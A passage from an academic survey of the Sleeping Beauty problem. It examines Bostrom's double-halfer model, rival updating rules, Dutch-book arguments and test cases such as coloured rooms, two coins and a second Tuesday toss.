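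| | h1 | t1 | t2 | h1m | t1m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Before she hears the day | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| After she hears the day | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Both of Bostrom's answers come from one prior by ordinary conditionalization, so the model is coherent. But the prior makes h1 twice as probable as t1 and h1m only as probable as t1m, even though h1m and t1m are h1 and t1 a few minutes later. If the ratio stayed at two to one, Beauty's credence in heads after learning that it is Monday would be 2/3. The dispute is therefore about whether a prior may give the later pair different odds from the earlier pair.

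People who have pooled their information should arguably agree, even if Aumann's theorem does not cover their case. Barlow formulates this idea as a Principle of Equivalent Information. If an outside observer telephones Beauty's room on Monday, she will answer however the coin landed. Neither of them then knows anything about the experiment that the other does not, so they should give heads the same probability. The observer has learned nothing about the coin and gives heads a probability of 1/2.

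This supports Bostrom's second answer over Lewis's 2/3. However, Barlow also applies the principle to conditional credences, so Beauty's credence in heads given that it is Monday must also be 1/2, whereas Bostrom makes it 2/3. Barlow proves that, under mild conditions, this principle and the indifference principle together allow only one assignment of probabilities. That assignment weights each world by its number of awakenings, so Beauty's credence in heads on waking is 1/3. A double halfer can agree with the observer once they have talked, but cannot let Beauty plan on that agreement beforehand.

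### "Today is Monday", a few minutes later

Ackermans argues that ordinary conditionalization applies to Beauty's case. It requires that she remain certain of everything she was certain of, and that she know her sentences express the same propositions before and after the update. "Today" refers to a whole day, so "today is Monday" expresses the same proposition at 12:00 and at 12:05. Beauty can rely on this because she has been awake the whole time, whereas someone who knew at 11 p.m. that it was Monday and has not seen a clock for some time cannot, because midnight may have passed. Beauty should therefore set P+(heads) equal to P(heads | Monday), and a double halfer who refuses is rejecting an unproblematic use of conditionalization.

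Bostrom denies that the proposition stays the same, and he could add that Beauty loses a certainty. On waking, she is certain that nobody has told her the day, but she no longer is once the experimenters tell her. Ackermans's illustration avoids this complication because the agent's only indexical belief is about what day it is.

Everyone who learns something loses the certainty of not having learned it yet, so if that loss were enough to suspend conditionalization, nobody could ever use it. Ackermans also answers those who think that an indexical proposition is available only at a single instant. They too need some way of carrying beliefs from one moment to the next. If the grocery store is closed on Mondays, your credence that it is closed today should not change between 13:00 and 13:01 merely because a minute has passed. So Beauty can imagine having heard a moment earlier that it is Monday,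 conditionalize at that point, and keep the result, provided the interval is too short to change whether it is Monday or how its being Monday bears on the coin.

Bostrom has to say that learning it is Monday changes how Monday bears on the coin. Monday favours heads only while Beauty has a duplicate in the tails world, and she has none once she knows the day. This gives the double halfer a reason to depart from Bayesian updating, so Ackermans is wrong to call the departure unmotivated. But the reason comes from the model's credence rule, and someone who does not already accept that rule will find it odd that a fact stops being relevant once Beauty learns it.

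### Other routes to the same numbers

Meacham openly replaces conditionalization. On his rule, "compartmentalized conditionalization", a person starts from hypothetical priors, the credences she ought to have with no evidence at all. She then

1. gives zero to every position in every world that her evidence rules out;
2. rescales the worlds that still contain a possible position, keeping the ratios of their priors;
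3. divides each world's credence among its remaining positions, in proportion to their priors.

When Beauty learns that it is Monday, she rules out Tuesday in the tails world but not the tails world itself. Under Meacham's rule, Tuesday's credence of 1/4 therefore goes to Monday in the same world, and her credence in heads stays at 1/2. These credences match Bostrom's if Meacham's hypothetical priors treat indistinguishable positions alike. Both philosophers use the same rule, but Bostrom presents it as consistent with conditionalization, while Meacham presents it as a substitute. Meacham does not need to distinguish t1 from t1m or argue that any credence is undefined.

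Meacham also offers a motive that Bostrom lacks. Suppose you are watching an accurate clock and are undecided between worlds A and B. At 9:00 you might be at 9:00 in A or at 9:00 in B. A minute later you have ruled out both positions and replaced them with 9:01 in A and 9:01 in B. If you only conditionalize hypothetical priors over positions, your credence in A could jump for no reason. Meacham's rule prevents this automatically, because your credence in a world changes only when a world becomes possible or is ruled out. The alternative is to add a principle linking each position to its successor. That principle would require the odds of h1m to t1m to match those of h1 to t1, which would rule out the prior in the table above.

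Meacham also gives a case against Lewis's way of updating. A reliable enemy threatens to spend the hour after midnight creating a great many brains in vats, each with experiences just like yours, and the next hour destroying them. On Lewis's view, your credence in the threat stays the same when the brains are created but falls when they are destroyed, because most of the positions you might have occupied are gone. You therefore wake up almost certain that she did not carry out the threat, although you went to bed almost certain that she would. This is a good reason to doubt that ruling out positions within a world should count against that world. Thirders don't face the same problem, since their credence in the threat would first rise and then fall back.

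Bradley replies that it is misleading to picture updating as eliminating possibilities and keeping the ratios of the rest. In the Monty Hall problem, you choose door 3, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens door 1 to show that it is empty. Door 2 now has a probability of 2/3, because the host was certain to open door 1 if the prize was behind door 2, and only half likely to if it was behind door 3. Just crossing out "the prize is behind door 1" would leave doors 2 and 3 equally likely. Meacham can get the right answer by treating the host's choice as part of each possible world. But Bradley thinks that Monday resembles the open door, because it is certain on heads and only half likely on tails, and so should favour heads. Bostrom needs the same reply as Meacham, for whom a Monday awakening is certain in both worlds and "half likely" describes only Beauty's uncertainty about her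 place in the tails world.

Meacham's *Unravelling the Tangled Web* (2010) suggests that Sleeping Beauty involves issues unrelated to self-location, which philosophers should settle separately. Schwarz reports that he and Meacham arrived at the same replacement for conditionalization, and that under the usual idealizations it uniquely maximizes expected accuracy. So both share Bostrom's view that the standard formula needs repair when credences concern one's own location. But under a repaired formula, Beauty's earlier credences might still constrain her later ones.

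Joel Pust's 2012 argument, which Ackermans reports, is closer to Bostrom's. Pust held that nobody can conditionalize on a newly acquired self-locating belief, because the belief was not available earlier and so had no prior credence. This would support Bostrom's claim that Beauty had no prior opinion for P+ to contradict. But the argument is far too general to support 1/2, because it would block every such update, including the thirder's step from 1/3 to 1/2, and it doesn't determine which credence to adopt instead. Ackermans adds that it has the awkward consequence that "it is raining now", thought at 12:05, could not be the same proposition as "it will rain in five minutes", thought at 12:00.

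Bostrom's model fits best with time-slice rationality, a view that Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss defend and that Builes applies to the problem in *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*. On this view, what you should believe now does not depend directly on what you believed earlier, and your past and future opinions matter only in the way that other people's do. So no basic rule requires Beauty's credence in heads to rise when she learns the day. In Michael Titelbaum's formal framework it must rise, even when we account for her knowing that the researchers told her the day. Builes answers that the framework relies on a principle connecting credences at different times, which a time-slicer has no reason to accept.

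This removes an objection, but Builes also has a positive argument for the numbers. Measure the inaccuracy of a credence h in heads by the square of its distance from the truth, counting heads as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. If Beauty minimizes her expected total inaccuracy over all her awakenings, she minimizes

½(1 − h)² + ½(h² + h²),

which gives h = 1/3. If she minimizes the expected average per awakening, the second bracket becomes h² and the answer is 1/2. Once she knows that it is Monday, both methods give 1/2. Builes argues that a time-slicer should choose the average. She cares about the accuracy of her present moment, and since she does not know which moment that is, she averages over the candidates. The total also depends on who wakes on Tuesday. If it is a duplicate instead of Beauty, her own total includes only one awakening in either world, and the answer becomes 1/2.

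Builes thinks that such dependence on personal identity is absurd. Suppose that a surgeon replaces half of Beauty's body before Tuesday, and her credence that the person who wakes will be her is 1/2. If she answers 1/3 for repeated awakenings and 1/2 for duplicates, her credence in heads should be 5/12. If she then reads some metaphysics and lowers her credence in being the same person to 1/4, her credence in heads should rise to 11/24. (The paper gives 3/8 because it swaps the two weights.) Nobody should be able to learn how a coin landed by reading about personal identity. Bostrom's rule avoids this because it counts agent-parts regardless of whose they are.

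The argument shows that it should not matter whether two agent-parts belong to the same person, but not that one may ignore what the other thinks. Suppose another person with your priors and your method told you their credence in heads given that it is Monday. If you then learned that it was Monday, you would normally adopt that credence. A time-slicer who treats Beauty's earlier self as another person therefore still has to explain why Beauty should not adopt her earlier self's credence in the same way. The available explanation is Bostrom's, that the earlier Beauty might have had a duplicate and the later one knows that she does not.

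## Bets and test cases brought against the model

In the hybrid model, Beauty's credence in heads conditional on its being Monday is 2/3, but her credence in heads is only 1/2 once she learns that it is Monday. A bookie might exploit this difference with a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable given her credences but together guarantee her a loss. A referee prompted Bostrom to construct one at the end of his paper.

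### Beauty and the Bookie

The bookie goes to sleep when Beauty does and takes the same drug, so he never has relevant information that she lacks. Each time they wake, before either knows the day, he offers her a waking bet. If it is Monday, she wins $10 on heads and loses $20 on tails. If it is Tuesday, neither of them pays anything. After the researchers tell them both that it is Monday, he offers a Monday bet, on which she wins $15 on tails and loses $15 on heads. If she takes every bet, she wins $10 and loses $15 on heads, and loses $20 and wins $15 on tails, for a net loss of $5 either way.

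By the model's numbers, both bets are fair. Given that it is Monday, the waking bet is worth (2/3) × $10 − (1/3) × $20 = 0, and the Monday bet is an even bet at a credence of 1/2. (The bookie could add a few cents to each if she needed persuading.)

Bostrom replies that Beauty should take the Monday bet and refuse the waking bet. The bookie does not know the day, so he has to offer the waking bet at every awakening. Beauty cannot tell the awakenings apart, so she will accept it every time or never. Accepting would mean making two bets if the coin lands tails but only one if it lands heads. When the number of bets depends on the outcome, fair odds can differ from one's credence. Suppose you are 90% confident that the trillionth digit of π is not 7, and a stranger offers you an even $1 bet that it is not. If the digit is 7, you must make the bet a hundred times. You would be risking $100 to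 win $1, so you should refuse without changing your mind about the digit. Beauty knows that the drug may put her in a similar position, so she can refuse the waking bet to limit her losses.

The comparison between the stranger's bets and Beauty's is imperfect, because you would have to pay up on all of the stranger's bets, whereas Beauty's Tuesday bet is void and so cannot change what her bets are worth together. If the stranger cancelled every bet after the first, his offer would be an ordinary even bet and you should take it. Bostrom acknowledges that the Tuesday bet pays nothing, but says the example needs it because a bookie who made offers only on Monday would have to know the day. This explains why the bookie offers the Tuesday bet, but not why that bet should matter to Beauty.

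Still, the rejoinder does not show that she should accept the bet. Judged on Sunday, a policy of accepting the waking bet wins $10 on heads and loses $20 on tails, so its expected value is −$5 whether or not there is a void bet on Tuesday. The bet looks fair when she wakes only because she assigns half of her credence in tails to Tuesday, when she has nothing at stake.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

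Whether Beauty should accept depends on what she counts as a consequence of accepting. Under causal decision theory, she considers only what her present choice would bring about. Her credences are 1/2 in H1 and 1/4 in each of T1 and T2, so the waking bet is worth

$10/2 − $20/4 = 0.

Under evidential decision theory, she also considers what her choice indicates about the other day. If it is Tuesday and she accepts, she has almost certainly accepted on Monday too, and lost $20. The loss then counts in both tails situations, and the bet is worth

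$10/2 − $20/2 = −$5.

Bostrom mentions neither theory, but his assumption that Beauty accepts the bet on both occasions or on neither helps him only if she reasons in the second way.

Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, examined which combinations of credences and decision theory are safe from Dutch books. Christopher Hitchcock had proposed a Dutch book against halfers. On Sunday, Beauty takes an even bet of $15 on tails, and at each awakening she takes an even bet of $10 on heads. She loses $5 however the coin lands, because on tails she wakes twice and loses the waking bet each time. A halfer who follows causal decision theory considers every bet fair. A halfer who follows evidential decision theory counts both losses, values the waking bet at $10/2 − $20/2 = −$5, and refuses it.

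Briggs then built a Dutch book against evidential thirders. On Sunday, Beauty takes an even bet of $15 on heads. At each awakening, she accepts a bet that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. She expects to win the $5 twice on tails, so she values this bet at (2/3) × $10 − (1/3) × $20 = 0. Together, the bets again lose her $5.

The number of awakenings should enter the calculation exactly once. Thirders include it in their credences and evidential reasoners include it in the stakes, so a causal halfer leaves it out and an evidential thirder counts it twice. Briggs proves that causal thirders and evidential halfers, who each count it once, are immune to Dutch books, assuming that Beauty always bets the same way at awakenings she cannot distinguish. The proof covers bets that pay the same at every awakening in a world. The bookie's waking bet does not pay the same at every awakening, but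 the calculation above gives the same result.

A double halfer can answer Hitchcock by adopting evidential decision theory. Zhang, who defends Lewis's credences, argues that causal decision theory is unsuitable for this problem, which would leave thirders exposed to a Dutch book instead. But Kai Draper and Joel Pust give a Dutch book against Lewisian halfers. The bookie trades with Beauty on Sunday, when her credence in heads is 1/2, and again after she learns that it is Monday, when it is 2/3. The Monday bet is not repeated at a second awakening, so the choice of decision theory makes no difference. In Bostrom's model, Beauty's credence is 1/2 both times, so this Dutch book does not work against her.

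However, *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) describes a problem for evidential decision theory too. In its example, Beauty wakes on both days. One coin determines whether her room on Monday is white or black, and a second determines whether her room on Tuesday is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. On Sunday she takes a bet that wins 22 if the second coin lands "grey" and loses 20 if it lands "opposite". Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, the bookie offers her a bet that wins 9 on "opposite" and loses 24 on "grey". If she takes every bet, she loses 2 however the coins land.

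If Beauty wakes in a white room, three possible worlds remain, each with one white awakening, so halfers and thirders alike should give each a credence of 1/3. "Opposite" is true in two of them. A causal reasoner values the bet at (2/3) × 9 − (1/3) × 24 = −2 and declines. An evidential reasoner thinks that if she accepts in a white room, she also accepts in a black one, since the two situations are symmetrical. She expects to win twice if "opposite" is true, so she values the bet at (2/3) × 18 − (1/3) × 24 = 4 and accepts.

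She could avoid the loss by drawing conclusions only about awakenings exactly like her present one, but she seems to have no reason to accept in one room and not in the other. Conitzer considers whether Bostrom could put the white and black awakenings in one reference class and leave out the grey ones. Her credence in "opposite" would then fall to 1/2, and she would decline the bet. But the only apparent reason for excluding the grey awakenings is that the bookie makes no offer in grey rooms, and her credences should not depend on that.

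Bostrom could answer more simply by having Beauty follow whichever betting policy looked best on Sunday. She would then refuse the bookie's waking bet, which was worth −$5 on Sunday, and Conitzer's room bet, which was worth −3. This fits Bostrom's talk of damage control better than evidential decision theory does. However, her waking credences would then not affect her bets, so thirders could adopt the same policy.

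### Bradley's three bets

Bradley offers another Dutch book against the hybrid model. Before Beauty knows the day, she bets £1 at even odds that it is Monday. She also takes a bet, void on Tuesday, that wins her £18 on heads and loses her £24 on tails. If she then learns that it is Monday, she bets £21 on tails at even odds.

| | Monday, heads | Monday, tails | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the day | +1 | +1 | −1 |
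| Conditional bet | +18 | −24 | 0 |
| Final bet | −21 | +21 | 0 |
| Net | −2 | −2 | −1 |

Bradley argues that Beauty cannot blame this loss on the drug. She loses money within each awakening, without sleeping or forgetting anything between the bets, and the size and existence of the bets are not correlated with their outcomes.

Bostrom's reply still applies here, because the conditional bet has the same structure as the bookie's waking bet. If Beauty counts only her present awakening, the conditional bet is worth £18/2 − £24/4 = £3. If she treats today's choice as evidence that she makes the same choice on the other day, the bet is worth £18/2 − £24/2 = −£3, and she refuses it. The other two bets together lose her £20 on heads and win her £21 on tails, so they do not guarantee a loss.

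The reply works only because the same person bears the losses on both days. Suppose instead that the Tuesday awakening belongs to a doppelganger, as in Bostrom's example, and that each woman cares only about her own money. Bostrom's rule assigns the same credences. A woman who accepts the conditional bet may infer that her counterpart also accepts it, but her counterpart's losses cost her nothing. The bet is therefore worth £3 to her under either decision theory. She takes all three bets and loses £2 if she is Beauty or £1 if she is the doppelganger. Nobody has forgotten anything, so she has no damage from memory loss to limit. Thirders avoid the loss because they value the conditional bet at £18/3 − £24/3 = −£2. Lewisian halfers avoid it because they give heads 2/3 when they learn that they are Beauty, and so refuse the final bet.

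A guaranteed loss over time may not be a sign of irrationality. David Christensen pointed out that a bookie can also profit from a husband and wife who disagree, though neither is irrational. Perhaps the earlier and later Beauty are like the couple. Bradley replies that Beauty does more than change her opinion, because she judges in advance that its being Monday would be evidence for heads, then doesn't treat it as evidence when she learns that it is Monday. Bostrom would say that she has also become an agent-part without a duplicate. Anyone who accepts that explanation can regard the loss as the result of a reasonable change of mind, while anyone who finds it inadequate already has an objection that doesn't depend on the bets.

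### Coloured rooms

Other objections concern what Briggs calls the Halfer Rule and do not involve money. This rule drops the possible worlds excluded by the evidence and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. Bostrom's credence rule implies it, because he divides each world's probability among its agent-parts, and their shares add up to that probability. His paper does not discuss the next three cases, but his rule gives a definite answer in each.

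Bradley devised the first case against Meacham, whose rule gives the same credences. If the coin lands heads, the researchers toss another coin to decide whether Beauty wakes on Monday in a white room or a black one. If it lands tails, she wakes in a white room on one day and a black room on the other. Before she opens her eyes, her credence in heads is 1/2. Suppose that she then sees white. This rules out the heads world with a black room, which had a probability of 1/4, but neither of the tails worlds, because each contains a white awakening. Her credence in heads becomes

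(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3.

By the same calculation, her credence in heads would also have fallen to 1/3 if she had seen black. So before she opens her eyes, she gives heads a credence of 1/2 while knowing that whatever she sees will lower it to 1/3. Bradley calls this untenable, and Cian Dorr made a similar argument.

On Bostrom's rule, Beauty can lower her credence in heads without the researchers' help. Briggs suggests that she take a coin of her own to bed and toss it ten times whenever she wakes. If she wakes twice, the chance of getting the same sequence both times is only 1 in 1,024, so her credence in heads drops almost exactly to 1/3 whatever sequence she gets. The rule therefore gives 1/2 in the original problem only if she notices nothing that could differ between awakenings.

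The same effect weakens Bostrom's answer to the Presumptuous Philosopher. Suppose each observer's experience is partly random, and one's own is so unusual that even the larger cosmos would probably not contain it twice. It is then about a trillion times more likely that someone has exactly this experience under the theory with a trillion times more observers, so the rule favours that theory by the same factor, as the philosopher did. Bostrom avoids this conclusion only if both theories make it practically certain that someone has exactly one's own evidence.

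### Two coins

Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, removes the extra awakening on tails, which one might suspect of causing the trouble. The researchers toss two fair coins on Sunday. They wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday however the coins land, showing her one coin on Monday and the other on Tuesday. She cannot tell the coins apart. The question is how confident she should be that they match.

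On Sunday her credence that the coins match is 1/2. When she wakes and sees a head, she can rule out only the world in which both coins landed tails. Three equally probable worlds remain and the coins match in one of them, so the rule gives 1/3. It also gives 1/3 if she sees a tail. If the researchers then tell her the day, two worlds remain and her credence returns to 1/2, whichever day it is. Both changes occur during a single awakening, although she could have predicted them and has forgotten nothing in between. Thirders avoid this because they give double weight to the world with two heads, in which she sees a head on both days, so their credence that the coins match stays at 1/2.

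Conitzer considers how a halfer might respond. Beauty could treat her present awakening as a random draw from all her awakenings in the actual world. Seeing a head is then certain if both coins landed heads and has a probability of 1/2 if only one did, so her credence in a match is

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8) = 1/2.

This method also gives heads a probability of 1/2 in the coloured rooms. John Pittard accepts one drawback of the method, which is that in some experiments two participants who share all their information should still disagree. A more immediate difficulty for Bostrom is that if Beauty uses the method when she learns that it is Monday in the original problem, her credence in heads rises to Lewis's 2/3.

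### A second toss on Tuesday

Michael Titelbaum's 2012 case adds a coin toss on Tuesday to the original experiment, but the result has no effect on anything. When Beauty wakes, how confident should she be that today's toss will land heads?

In H1 today's toss lands heads, in T1 it lands tails, and in T2 it is a fresh toss of a fair coin. On Bostrom's credences, the answer is

1/2 + (1/4) × (1/2) = 5/8.

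Titelbaum imagines the researchers offering to let Beauty toss the coin herself. If she is a double halfer, she is more than 50% confident that it will land heads, even though she knows that it is fair and hasn't been tossed yet. Lewisian halfers also exceed 50%, at 5/8, while thirders give 1/3 + (1/3) × (1/2) = 1/2. Titelbaum thinks the result is particularly embarrassing for double halfers because, on his account, they reject Lewis's view to avoid having Beauty expect heads from a fair coin that nobody has tossed.

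Pust accepts the figure but denies that double halfers have any special reason to be embarrassed. He asks what Beauty can conclude from the known chances, a kind of reasoning called direct inference. Today's toss is a toss of a fair coin, which supports 1/2. But Beauty also knows the chances for the experiment as a whole:

- There is a 1/2 chance that she is awake for only one toss and it lands heads.
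- There is a 1/4 chance that she is awake for two tosses, one heads and one tails.
- There is a 1/4 chance that no toss lands heads on a day when she is awake.

If she gives equal credence to the two tosses in the middle case, these chances support 5/8. When direct inferences conflict, the usual rule is to prefer the one based on more specific information. Pust argues that neither is more specific here, because one concerns a toss within an experiment and the other the experiment itself. The two inferences therefore undermine each other, so the chances do not favour the thirder's 1/2 over 5/8. He does not claim that 5/8 is correct. He adds that no comparable conflict supports Lewis's 2/3 in the original problem, so a double halfer can still reject it.

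Ackermans replies that the argument for 5/8 depends on a premise thirders deny, that on waking Beauty should still give the Monday toss a 1/2 probability of heads. Thirders can reject this premise by using the argument from dreams, which Ackermans also uses against Lewis. It implies that being woken today is evidence for tails, which makes Beauty's evidence inadmissible about the Monday toss. Thirders can therefore reject the inference to 5/8 and keep the inference to 1/2. Double halfers must do the reverse, relying on the chance for "Monday's toss" but not for "today's toss", and Ackermans finds no argument for this difference in treatment.

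This criticism is less damaging to Bostrom than to the double halfers Titelbaum describes, because Bostrom supports 1/2 with the Presumptuous Philosopher and the High Roller rather than deriving it from the chances. His model also limits Beauty's confidence in heads. Even if tails led to a million further awakenings, each with its own idle toss, her credence that today's toss will land heads would be just under 3/4, whereas Lewis's ghost was 99.8% confident of ten heads in a row.

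But Titelbaum's case raises another problem for double halfers, which Pust's argument about chances does not address. Suppose the researchers are about to tell Beauty what day it is. If it is Monday, Bostrom's rule gives today's toss a 1/2 probability of heads. If it is Tuesday, the toss has no effect on the experiment, and the probability is also 1/2. So Beauty knows that her credence in heads will fall from 5/8 to 1/2 when she hears the day, whichever day it is. Lewisian halfers avoid this problem because they would give heads 2/3 on Monday and 1/2 on Tuesday. They think Monday is three times as likely as Tuesday, so the weighted average is 5/8.
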